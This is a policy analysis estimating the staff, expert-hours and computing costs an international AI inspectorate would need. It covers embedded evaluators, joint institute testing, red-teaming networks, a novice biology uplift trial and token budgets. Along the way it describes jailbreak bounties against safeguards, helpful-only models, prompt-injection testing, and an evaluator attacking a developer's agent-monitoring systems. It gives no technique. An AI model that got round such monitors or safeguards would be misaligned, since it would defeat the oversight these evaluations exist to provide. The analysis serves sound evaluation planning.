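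Relations between evaluators and employees are also strained. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators will get less done per hour if employees are afraid to talk to them.

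A permanent team of six at each developer uses six person-years a year per developer, as much as AISI may spend on measuring the capabilities of two to four models. If the team needs 1.4 to 2.1 support staff per evaluator, as in the nuclear inspectorate, the total is 14 to 19 people per developer. OpenAI's four outside groups may have more than six people there at one time. Assuming the three other than Apollo send four people each, the peak would be 18.

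Most of this work would be in addition to capability testing. METR and Apollo are mainly examining how OpenAI's models behave in training and whether the company would notice misbehaviour. An embedded team could also run capability tests on unfinished models, but the same six people could hardly do both jobs well. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team of that size to spend most of its capacity on reading. He compares the labs with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners. His firm sells security services, but the comparison is reasonable.

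Smaller jobs inside a developer can still be worthwhile. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Three 40-hour weeks are 7.5% of a person-year. One person could finish the job partly because it had a clear target.

Developers can also slow evaluators down. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, much as states can refuse particular nuclear inspectors. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, so a single conversation may lead to days of checking. An inspectorate would need spare staff in case a developer rejects some of its evaluators, and better legal terms for using what employees tell it.

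Funding for this work is growing quickly on the developers' side. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or about $400 million a year between them. At the exchange rate The New York Times uses, that is about four and a half times AISI's £66 million. METR does not accept payment for its work with developers, and Transluce is not taking any for its OpenAI pilot, although both use computing that developers supply. An inspectorate would hire from the same small group of people as these organisations.

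### Joint testing between institutes

National institutes have tried to share the work through an international network that began in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a pilot that month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and compared their methods.

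In a second exercise, members divided the work by language and checked how models responded to harmful requests in languages their own staff speak. This probably saves staff, since a central body would otherwise have to hire speakers of each language. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

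The institutes do not appear to have published the hours they spent, so any saving has to be estimated. Suppose a set of tests takes 1,000 hours to design and 200 hours to run and review, nine institutes each want a result, and each institute spends 100 hours on coordination when they share the work.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each institute works alone | 9 × (1,000 + 200) | 10,800 |
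| Shared design, each runs the tests | 1,000 + 9 × (200 + 100) | 3,700 |
| One trusted team does everything | 1,000 + 200 | 1,200 |

Sharing the design saves about two thirds of the work compared with nine separate efforts, but it still takes three times as long as one team whose result everyone accepts. Repeating the runs is useful in the exercises so far because they were partly meant to find out whether different institutes get the same answer. A permanent inspectorate could repeat a sample of its runs at a second institute and accept a single result for the rest.

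Sharing tests also helps only if the institutes have access to the same model. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, so the network's other members outside the United States could not run their tests on it.

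## How many expert-hours go into a human-led test of one model?

The national institutes test models mainly with their own staff, but developers also hire outside experts by the hour. Those experts probably spend 30 to 1,250 hours probing one model in one domain, such as biology, with 150 hours a reasonable middle value. The range is wide partly because many published figures count people rather than hours, and some totals include work that doesn't measure a model's abilities.

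### Probing, safeguard testing and controlled trials

In probing, specialists work with a model by hand to find out what it can do. A virologist might ask the model why an experiment failed and judge whether its answer would fix the problem. The developer can give these specialists a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has been trained not to refuse requests.

In safeguard testing, people try to get past the refusals and filters a developer has put around a model. A prompt that gets past them is called a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to look for one jailbreak that would make ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use other software, answer all ten biology and chemistry questions in a set. A winning entry would have shown that the safeguards could fail, but would have revealed little about the model's knowledge.

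In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without a model, then measure uplift, the difference in how many succeed.

Probing and controlled trials measure capability. An inspectorate would have to budget separately for safeguard testing, which measures how well the developer's defences work and matters a great deal for a decision about release.

### What developers have disclosed

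OpenAI is usually said to have used more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 in 2023 and more than 100 to test GPT-4o in 2024. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) discusses the testing of both models but gives neither number. These headcounts don't help much with a staffing estimate, since 100 experts might have spent an afternoon each or a month each. Manual exercises have ranged from fewer than 100 testers to 1,000 or more, according to the survey in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), and at least one of those with over 100 testers used crowdworkers instead of experts.

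Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who learned to converse with its model, jailbreak it and assess it. It also gives a rule of thumb that subject specialists and language-model specialists together need 100 hours or more with a model to understand its true abilities in one domain. The project also produced quantitative tests that Anthropic could reuse, so a second model might have needed less time.

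OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, are lower. OpenAI invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. Two virologists from SecureBio also spent about ten hours probing it by hand. The total is 31 to 45 hours if ten hours was the virologists' combined time, or 41 to 55 if each of them spent ten hours.

The true total was higher than 31 hours. Eight SecureBio staff worked with the model in all, and experts from Signature Science, which specialises in national security work in the life sciences, designed scenarios to test whether it could help create new biological threats. OpenAI's account of their work does not include hours. The 31 hours also exclude the time of 19 scientists with doctorates who answered laboratory questions to give OpenAI a human baseline, because that work belongs to test design.

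Some of the experts' time went into finding the product's faults. During SecureBio's testing, the agent began to answer after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds instead of running long chains of searches. It then scored below o3, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of questions. The seven experts also found the agent weaker at tasks that required action than at answering questions. OpenAI thinks this may be due to incomplete responses and technical glitches. An inspectorate would need hours in reserve to repeat a test when something like this happens halfway through.

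OpenAI reports that over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That is an average of about 12.5 hours each. CyberScoop at the time quoted OpenAI's document as giving more than 9,000 hours, but the lower figure is better supported because it appears in the current version and, according to SC Media, an OpenAI spokesperson also put the total at about 5,000.

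The 5,000 hours come to 3.1 person-years, probably more than Britain's AI Security Institute spends on measuring what one model can do. But much of that time went to testing safeguards, the purpose of two of OpenAI's three groups of campaigns. One group tested safeguards in ChatGPT and the other in the interface that software developers use to access the model. OpenAI doesn't break down the hours by group.

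Even the campaign on violent attacks is hard to classify as a test of ability or of behaviour. OpenAI asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to assess how useful GPT-5 would be for planning an attack. Assuming each worked the average 12.5 hours, they spent about 310 hours. In the headline result, testers judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in 65% of blind comparisons. OpenAI attributes this to the level of detail in the answers and to a new kind of safety training. A model can win such a comparison by giving less detail than it could, so the result reflects behaviour more than ability.

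OpenAI's 2026 documents also mix capability testing with other work. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red teaming for cyber and biology capabilities, but lists external cyber red-team campaigns under safeguard testing. Nearly 200 partners also tried GPT-5.5 before release and commented on real uses, but this customer feedback should not count as testing. The internal and external jailbreak testing that OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra is also safeguard work. A capability-testing budget based on totals like these would include too many expert-hours.

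Amazon bought its biology testing from the consulting firm Deloitte, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025). The testing was mainly a panel of 30 questions about knowledge and reasoning that could help someone develop or use biological weapons. An inspectorate could put 30 questions to every new model in very little time. But the panel would miss any ability the questions did not cover, and like any fixed test, it would become less useful with repeated use.

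### How a red-teaming network works

A red-teaming network is a developer's standing pool of outside experts. OpenAI (2023) recruited for its network through an open call that closed on 1 December 2023. It wanted specialists in fields from chemistry and cybersecurity to law and child safety, and did not require experience with AI. Its selection criteria included proven expertise, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. Members could commit to as little as five to ten hours a year, and OpenAI invites only some of them to each project.

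OpenAI pays members for their time on a project but did not give a rate in its call for applications. Members work under a non-disclosure agreement and may have to keep their work confidential indefinitely. OpenAI has published many of the findings in its own documents, but it decides which ones to release.

Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal teams also generally decide which areas to test first, because they have seen the early results and know how the company built the model. The outside experts can then narrow or widen the list. They get open-ended instructions for exploratory work, but for structured work OpenAI may specify the domain, the threat and the reporting format. OpenAI also decides which version of the model they see. A very early version has no safeguards to interfere with testing, but it is harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do.

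According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the results of red teaming can depend heavily on who is in the team, what instructions they get and which tools the model can use. An inspectorate that borrowed a developer's network of experts would therefore have to write the instructions itself and choose the version of the model.

### Hiring by the hour or employing inspectors

Salaried inspectors probably cost less per hour than outside experts. At the nuclear inspectorate's full cost of about €277,000 per member of staff, an hour costs €173 (€277,000 ÷ 1,600 hours). No developer's pay rate is available, so this estimate assumes that an outside expert charges €200 an hour and that a member of staff spends five hours recruiting, briefing and debriefing each expert. If the expert works for 12.5 hours, as the average GPT-5 tester did, the staff time adds €69 an hour (5 × €173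 ÷ 12.5), for a total of €269.

But the inspectorate has to pay a salaried specialist all year, whether or not there is a model to test. For €277,000 it could buy about 1,030 hours from outside experts. A salaried specialist is cheaper only if the inspectorate needs more than 1,030 hours of their work a year, or about seven models at 150 hours each. If a specialist costs €400,000 a year, which is plausible in this labour market, the threshold rises to about 1,330 hours, or nine models. The inspectorate should probably employ its cyber specialists, since nearly every test needs them, and hire by the hour people with rare skills, such as virologists who have worked with dangerous pathogens.

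Staff would be easier to schedule than outside experts. To get 150 hours from people who each give 10 hours a year, the inspectorate would need 15 experts, all free in the few weeks before a release. Most would have other jobs, so the inspectorate would have to keep a much larger pool and vet everyone in it for security beforehand.

Independence is harder to judge. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts strengthen trust in the results because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. That is fair if the alternative is the developer's own employees, but an expert who hopes to be invited back has a reason not to annoy the company. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that early access to a model may give testers an advantage in their own research or business. An inspectorate's staff would not rely on a developer for their next job unless they hoped to work there, and many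 of them might.

The clearest advantage of staff is that they remember what they learned. OpenAI prefers new perspectives in each campaign, so the person who found the last model's most worrying ability may not test the next one. The developer mainly keeps the experts' prompts and findings. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that after GPT-4's testers discovered it could encrypt and decrypt text, OpenAI built further tests of that ability. An inspector who had tested several developers' models could also compare them, which confidentiality terms may prevent a network member from doing.

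A network also needs some salaried experts to run it. OpenAI has advertised for a biosafety red-teaming specialist, listing experience managing a bounty or expert review programme as an advantage. Ahmad and colleagues expect that, as models improve, testers will need deeper knowledge to tell whether an advanced answer is dangerous.

### What a controlled trial takes

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest trial of whether AI models help novices in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that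 block dangerous requests. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand.

The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though all the materials were harmless or low-risk. The tasks were measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Nobody gave the participants protocols or told them which materials to use. Staff judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

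The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore plausibly have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

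The secondary results are a little more favourable to the models. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The models of mid-2025 most likely helped novices modestly.

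The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A trial that could reliably detect a doubling would have to be far larger. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, that 13.2% succeed with it, and that the inspectorate wants a 90% chance of detecting the difference with the same kind of test (one-sided, at the 5% level). The standard approximation for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group:

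n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 350

That makes 700 participants, about four and a half times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Choosing tasks that roughly half of novices can do, or counting the steps each person completes, would be cheaper because either gives more information per participant.

The trial's 153 participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, or 14 person-years. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. At an assumed €25 an hour, their hourly pay alone would come to about €570,000. With 700 participants, the total would rise to about 104,000 hours and €2.6 million in hourly pay.

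Novices worked most of those hours, and the experts' share has to be assumed. Six full-time staff would work 4,800 hours, or three person-years, in six months. That is probably an underestimate, because the paper has 12 authors and the trial also needed sample couriers, an independent statistician, a three-person adjudication committee and an advisory board.

An inspectorate could not do this for every model. If it tested 15 models a year, the AI Security Institute's average, trials of this size would take about 340,000 participant-hours and 45 person-years of staff time annually. The trials would also be too slow. During this eight-week trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Hong and colleagues gave participants both as they came out, so the result describes a changing mixture of models. The results appeared about six months after the trial ended. OpenAI's *Deployment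 safety*, a list of its recent safety documents, includes two updates on one model, GPT-6 Luna, for October 2026 alone.

In 2025 Anthropic reported small controlled studies of weapons-related tasks, in which novices who used its newest model did somewhat better than those who didn't. Even the best plan from someone who had used the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Studies like these avoid most of the laboratory time, but they can't show whether someone can carry out the plan.

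A sensible compromise would be one large trial every year or two in a single domain, to check whether the cheaper tests are a good guide to how much a model helps people. Hong and colleagues found that strong scores on written biology tests may overstate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. But their trial may also understate what a more skilled user could get from a model. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Specialists would still have to probe each new model.

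### Low, middle and high values

The table gives the expert-hours needed to probe one model in one domain. It excludes safeguard testing, controlled trials, test design and the staff who run the automated tests, though the high value unavoidably includes some safeguard work.

| Value | Expert-hours | Source or assumption | Share of a person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | OpenAI's biology testing of ChatGPT agent: 7 × 3 hours, plus 10, rounded down | 2% |
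| Middle | 150 | Anthropic's biology project in 2023 | 9% |
| High | 1,250 | OpenAI's total for GPT-5: 5,000 hours ÷ 4 named topics, assuming an equal split | 78% |

The low value is a minimum because it excludes the experts whose hours OpenAI did not report. It suits a model that differs little from one the inspectorate has already tested.

The middle value, 150 hours, has the best source, but that source is three years old. Models in 2023 mostly answered questions, and an expert needs longer to follow today's agents through tasks with many steps. Better tools and reusable tests reduce the hours needed. Given Anthropic's rule of thumb of 100 hours or more, and the roughly 310 hours for GPT-5's campaign on violent attacks, 150 seems to be at least the right order of magnitude.

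The high value almost certainly overstates the probing GPT-5 received in any one domain, because two of the four topics, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads), are about safeguards. It is still useful as an upper limit for a model with abilities nobody has seen before. The AI Security Institute's 1.4 to 2.9 person-years of capability work per model, divided equally among its three main capability areas, come to about 750 to 1,550 hours each. Those hours include everything from setup to reporting, so 1,250 hours for probing alone would be a high estimate.

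The low and middle values come from biology, so using them for cyber or AI research is a further assumption. Experts may need fewer hours in cyber, where software can grade many of the results. They might need more in AI research, where a task can run for days and specialists may disagree about whether the result is good.

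## How much does it cost to run a model through the tests?

The computing for one thorough test in one domain would cost an inspectorate roughly $50,000 to $200,000 at 2026 prices, if the test's longest tasks take a skilled person about 20 hours. If they take a week, the same design would cost $1 million to $4 million. These estimates exclude the experts' hours and the writing of the tasks. An inspectorate could spend far less by limiting how many tokens a model may use on each attempt, but it would then underestimate the abilities it is meant to detect.

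The formula is simple:

inference cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token + grading

The inspectorate chooses the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the token budget, and the developer sets the price.

### How the token budget changes the result

AISI studied this by running the same models with budgets ranging from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The models made five attempts at each task in seven tests, which covered cyber operations, software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read, the software running the model replaced the earlier steps with a summary. Models could also submit a new answer after a wrong one.

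AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed with the time a skilled person needs. Token use grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has checked it only in cyber and software.

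AISI adds that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work. Those round figures rise faster with task length than the fitted exponents (0.7 to 1) imply. If an hour-long task needs 5 million tokens, a 40-hour task should need between 66 million (5 million × 40^0.7) and 200 million (5 million × 40). A billion tokens is therefore better treated as a generous budget for a week-long task than as the minimum. The budget still has to be well above the minimum, because AISI's fit uses the successful attempt with the fewest tokens on each task, and most attempts are less efficient.

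Tests with small token budgets miss some tasks that models can complete. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed AISI's simulated 20-hour attack on a corporate network.

The token budget has a large effect on AISI's estimate of a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

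Suppose an inspectorate's member states agree to restrict any model with a cyber horizon above eight hours, and the inspectorate caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens to save money. It would report a horizon of two hours for a model whose horizon is 14 hours, and the model would not be restricted. At $1 per million tokens and 1,000 attempts, the cap would save at most $47,500. The error would grow with each generation, since newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones do.

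The cap hurts performance most on the longest tasks, because they run out of tokens first. A government can allow for this only if the report states the budget, and most published results don't. Of the 61 published sources McFadyen and colleagues looked at for five of their tests, 69% did not state a token limit and 93% did not state a cost limit.

### Where a larger budget is worth paying for

Extra tokens do not help much on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. On two software tests, going beyond the largest budgets in common use added 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average in a sample of only 12 problems.

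Agents seem to gain most from a larger budget when they can check their own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. A biology test made of written questions may therefore need only a small budget, while a cyber or AI research test needs a large one. The gain also varies within cyber. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) had one model investigate an intrusion as a defender. Doubling its spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%.

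Where extra tokens do help, their benefit shrinks as the budget grows. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget that gives a reliable answer and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, but nobody has yet settled when a tester should stop increasing the budget.

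Splitting a test budget across several short attempts helps much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten attempts that each used a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Using ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. On FrontierMath the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. For long tasks, an inspectorate would have to pay for full-length attempts and repeat them.

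### A worked example

Running 100 tasks with 10 attempts each, at 50 million tokens per attempt, uses 50 billion tokens. The table also shows week-long tasks at a billion tokens per attempt, and a smaller set of those tasks that an inspectorate might be able to afford. All the inputs are assumptions that readers can change.

| Test | Calculation | Tokens | At $1 per million | At $4 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
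| Tasks of up to about 20 hours | 100 × 10 × 50 million | 50 billion | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Week-long tasks | 100 × 10 × 1 billion | 1 trillion | $1 million | $4 million |
| Fewer week-long tasks | 20 × 5 × 1 billion | 100 billion | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The smaller set costs 90% less but gives weaker evidence. A model that fails a task five times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5)).

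A better way to save money is to give each task a budget in proportion to its length. The 20-hour network attack required 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. Suppose the inspectorate allows 5 million per human hour and has 100 tasks, of which 50 take one hour, 30 take five hours and 20 take 20 hours. One pass through the set uses 3 billion tokens (250 million + 750 million + 2 billion), and ten passes use 30 billion. This costs 40% less than the flat budget of 50 million tokens per task, yet each 20-hour task gets 100 million tokens.

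The inspectorate could also make fewer attempts where the answer is already clear. AISI has released a program that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the program cut planned runs by 57% to 97% in trials on public tests. Those tests had short questions and many repetitions, so the saving on ten attempts at a 20-hour task would probably be smaller. The program also requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. That is the right choice for a safety test, where a single rare success may be what matters, but the savings will be smallest on the hardest tasks, which are also the most expensive.

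The formula covers only the final run. Elicitation also requires trial runs, which double the cost if they use as many tokens as the final run.

Attempts at long tasks also take days to run. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one mathematics problem in 15 hours for $218 and another in 16 hours for $247, or about $15 an hour. At that rate, a $1,000 attempt at a week-long task would take nearly three days and a $4,000 attempt about 11 days. The inspectorate can run many attempts side by side, but if a tool breaks on the second day of an attempt, it has to start that attempt again. It has a few weeks between receiving a model and the model's release, which is enough time for only a few rounds of attempts.

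Grading can cost as much as the computing. If each of the 1,000 attempts produces a written biology plan that takes a biologist 15 minutes to read, grading takes 250 hours and costs about €43,000 at €173 an hour for staff. A model can grade for less, but it can still be expensive. In PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, the agent's tokens cost about $8,000. Grading adds about $1,300 with a cheap model and about $16,600 with a more expensive one.

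### Why the bill is lower than the list price

Developers publish one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher price for output tokens, which it writes. An agent reads far more than it writes because the scaffold sends the model the whole record of the attempt so far at every step. Each step may therefore include a few thousand new tokens and perhaps 100,000 that the model has already read. With caching, the developer stores its processing of the repeated tokens and usually charges about a tenth of the ordinary input price for them.

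The table assumes that input costs $4 per million tokens and output costs $20, and that 90% of the agent's tokens are repeated input, 8% are new input and 2% are output.

| Kind of token | Share | Cost per million tokens, with caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 90% | 0.90 × $0.40 = $0.36 | 0.90 × $4 = $3.60 |
| New input | 8% | 0.08 × $4 = $0.32 | $0.32 |
| Output | 2% | 0.02 × $20 = $0.40 | $0.40 |
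| Total | 100% | $1.08 | $4.32 |

The $1 and $4 in the worked example could therefore be the prices of the same model with and without caching. Caching does not always work. Kassianik and colleagues sent most of their requests for each open model to a single provider so that it could reuse stored text, but the share of requests that missed the cache still varied from run to run. An inspectorate that ran a model on its own sealed computers would have to set up caching itself, and would pay for chips and electricity instead of tokens.

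Caching also makes published token budgets hard to compare. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts a repeated token as a tenth of a new one and an output token as two new ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts every token in full. For the agent in the table, 5 million tokens under the first method are about 24 million under the second. An agreement between states that set a token budget would need to specify how to count tokens.

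AISI's cyber attempts cost even less, about $10 on average and always less than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens each. If the most expensive attempt used its whole budget, it cost at most $1.20 per million tokens. The average cost per attempt was much lower than the maximum partly because an attempt can end as soon as the model succeeds. At $10 each, the 1,000 attempts in the worked example would cost $10,000. But AISI tested models released in November 2025 or earlier. A newer model that keeps working productively until its tokens run out would cost more, so $50,000 is the safer figure for planning.

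### What others have paid

Published costs range from the price of a restaurant meal to the price of a house. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, listed in the table, runs agents through nine public tests, from coding to customer service. Its costs and PaperBench's come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The mathematics costs come from *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The test consists of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

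| Test | Attempts | Bill | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 39 hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 (Kassianik and colleagues) | 117 | $42 | $0.36 |
| PaperBench, one agent, with grading (Hugging Face) | 20 | About $9,500 | $475 |
| Erdős problems, one model, official run (Epoch AI) | 68 | About $20,000 | $294 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 9 models (Hugging Face) | 21,730 | About $40,000 | $1.84 |
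| Erdős problems, all attempts with GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI) | About 190 | Over $220,000 | Roughly $1,150 |

The Leaderboard spent $40,000 to run each model through each test once. Running each test eight times, to measure how reliably the agents succeed, would cost about $320,000. Running PaperBench eight times would cost about $76,000 for a single agent. On two of the Leaderboard's tests, roughly 40% of runs hit an error in the test environment. An inspectorate that discarded and repeated all such runs would pay for about 1.7 runs for each usable one.

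Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score, because the score depends heavily on the scaffold. On a test of web browsing, one combination of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and got 40% of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. An inspectorate that spent its money on tokens and neglected the scaffold could pay about nine times as much for a worse measurement.

Tests of AI research ability may need rented chips as well as tokens, since the agent has to train its own models. One pass through MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, takes 1,800 hours on a graphics chip. Hugging Face prices the chip time at $2,700, about half of the roughly $5,500 total.

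The Erdős problems are the clearest example of how a spending cap can hide what a model can do. Epoch AI allowed each model one attempt per problem, at up to $300 and 72 hours. Models had to write their proofs in a language that a program can check, so grading was automatic. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more when Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different scaffolds. The successful attempts at those three cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the official cap would have ruled out all of them.

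Most of the $220,000 went on failed attempts. Astra solved five problems, at about $44,000 per solved problem, even though the cheapest successful attempt cost $47. A safety inspectorate would likewise spend little to confirm the abilities a model has and a great deal to establish that it lacks others, and it could still be wrong about those it ruled out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that, by 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the new solutions came from an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

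### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined scores on three public tests with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimate that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model through the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and used more tokens to reason.

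At these rates, the performance measured in the $50,000 test would cost $5,000 to $10,000 to reproduce a year later, while testing the new best model would cost $150,000 to $900,000. This projection is rough because two of the three tests consist of short questions, and the estimate for the third, a software test, is so uncertain that it is consistent with no fall in price. An inspectorate also sets its own token budget, so its bill need not follow the trend. But *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, reports that the largest useful token budget grows over time. An inspectorate that kept its budget fixed would therefore miss slightly more of what models can do each year.

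An inspectorate tests the newest models, so it should plan for rising costs. The expense is worthwhile because it gives governments a year or two of warning before the abilities the tests reveal become cheap. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Epoch AI researcher Cottier (2025) put the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year and argued that the abilities it reveals soon become cheap for everyone. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, an attack that costs $1,000 in tokens today would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) likewise argues that the cost of any given capability falls fast.

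Longer tasks cost more to run, but if the tokens needed rise no faster than human time, the cost of a successful attempt relative to a person's wages stays flat or falls. The 20-hour network attack needs at least 30 million tokens, which cost $30 to $120. A specialist at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $2,000. On the fitted trend, a 40-hour task would need 49 million to 60 million tokens, or $49 to $240, compared with $4,000 for the specialist. In both cases the AI costs about 1% to 6% as much as the person, though the comparison leaves out failed attempts.

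This gap suggests a more demanding standard for token budgets. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by joelbkr and METR colleagues, proposes letting an agent spend until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would cost. In one of the post's examples, agents spend a few dollars at most on machine-learning tasks that would each take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars.

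By that standard, even 50 million tokens is a low cap. At $4 per million tokens, a budget of $2,000 for each attempt at a 20-hour task would buy 500 million tokens, and 1,000 attempts would cost $2 million. Few inspectorates could pay that for every model. But a state or criminal group planning an attack would not stop at $50 if $2,000 were still cheaper than hiring someone. A reasonable compromise is to spend $2,000 per attempt on a handful of tasks near the agreed threshold and less on the rest.

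### Who pays for the computing?

Developers can easily spare the inspectorate this cost by giving it free access to their models. The tokens cost developers less than the list price, and METR and Transluce already accept computing from developers.

Free access gives the developer some control over the test. The developer could limit how fast the inspectorate may send requests, which would rule out long attempts in the weeks before a release. It could withdraw the offer after an unfavourable report. It would also know how much the inspectorate had used, and could use that to dispute the result. None of this requires bad faith, since a company short of chips in a launch week would have good reason to put customers first.

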